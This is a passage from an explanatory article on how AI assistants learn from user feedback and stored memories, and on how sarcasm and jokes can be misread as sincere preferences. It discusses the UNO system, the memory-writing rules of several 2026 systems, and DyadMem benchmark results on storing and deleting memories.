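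The researchers then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of answers in which only the one written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked which was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34 per cent of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Evaluations that rely on such judges can therefore make useful feedback appear not to help, which may explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results.

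To recognise a sarcastic "great job", a model usually has to detect that the job was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 72.2 per cent of the time when judging problems it couldn't fix without help, compared with 87.7 per cent otherwise. A model may therefore be most likely to take sarcastic praise literally when it hasn't detected its own mistake and the complaint would be most useful.

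The study didn't test this, because the researchers removed positive feedback beforehand. They also removed feedback that applied only to one user, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Removing such feedback makes sense for a model that everybody will use, but it discards much of what an assistant could learn about a particular person.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, try to filter out noise by checking how surprising the feedback is. Their system, UNO, turns each user's feedback into rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style". The model then guesses the rules from the original request alone, and UNO measures the gap between the guesses and the actual rules. It groups similar conversations and trains the model directly on the groups with small gaps. For groups with large gaps, it trains a separate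 critic to suggest changes to the model's drafts.

UNO improved Qwen3-8B's scores on all four groups of tasks in a benchmark with simulated users, for example from 72.4 to 76.3 on tasks with short inputs and outputs. It also beat the alternatives on real conversations. The main results don't cover sarcasm, but the researchers describe a closely related problem. When feedback differs greatly from what the model expects, the model can't distinguish valuable new information from noise. A sincere but unusual preference and a joke can both be surprising, so a system that gives surprising feedback less weight will learn more slowly from users with uncommon tastes. Using a critic reduces the damage from a joke without discarding the feedback altogether.

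### Remembering what users want

An assistant can also learn about its user without training. A language model extracts notes from each conversation, and the assistant consults them later. The instructions for writing these notes vary a good deal, and they partly determine whether a joke becomes a remembered preference.

The instructions in *Memory-R2* (2026) call for short third-person facts, such as "John wants to keep reaching for new goals". This format leaves out tone and most of the context. If an owner jokes that they would love their mother-in-law to live with them, the note might become "The owner wants their mother-in-law to live with them", and no later reader could tell from it that the owner was joking. *AnchorMem* (2026) tells the model to include emotional responses and plans "even if they seem minor", which probably makes the model more likely to store a passing exaggeration.

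*PSD* (2026) limits the model to five important facts per segment of conversation and tells it to ignore praise and thanks. The model would therefore not record a sarcastic "Great job", even if it took the remark literally, but it would not record sincere praise either. *MemGuard* (2026) includes a true-or-false field for marking a memory as uncertain. An assistant could use this field to store a possible joke without treating it as settled, but the field can't distinguish slight doubt from serious doubt.

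There is little direct evidence on whether assistants store jokes as facts, but *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models manage memories in general. Its benchmark contains 3,065 series of generated conversations between a user and an assistant. Human reviewers checked which memories a model should store from each conversation, and the researchers tested 20 models.

On average, 54 per cent of the memories stored by the 16 open models matched the reference memories, and the models captured only 15 per cent of what they should have. The four proprietary models averaged 61 and 18 per cent. Tao and colleagues report no separate score for jokes or exaggerations in their main results, so these figures don't measure how often the models stored a joke as a fact. Some jokes may go unrecorded simply because the models store far too little.

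Other parts of the test suggest how a stored joke could cause trouble. The models chose what to store from the current conversation alone, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones that a user often exaggerates. When they removed old memories, on average 84 per cent of the open models' deletions and 78 per cent of the proprietary models' were wrong, even though the researchers had supplied the correct memories to work from. A user who explains that a remark was a joke might therefore find that the assistant has kept it and deleted something true.

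The models were much better at using memories than at managing them. When given the correct memories, they answered 79 to 96 per cent of questions correctly. An assistant that uses correct memories this well will probably act just as readily on a false one.

Keeping the original remark would make such mistakes easier to correct. *Memory-R2* already tags each fact with the message it came from. If the owner later complained about a weekend with their mother-in-law, an assistant could reread the original message and reconsider whether the owner had been sincere.
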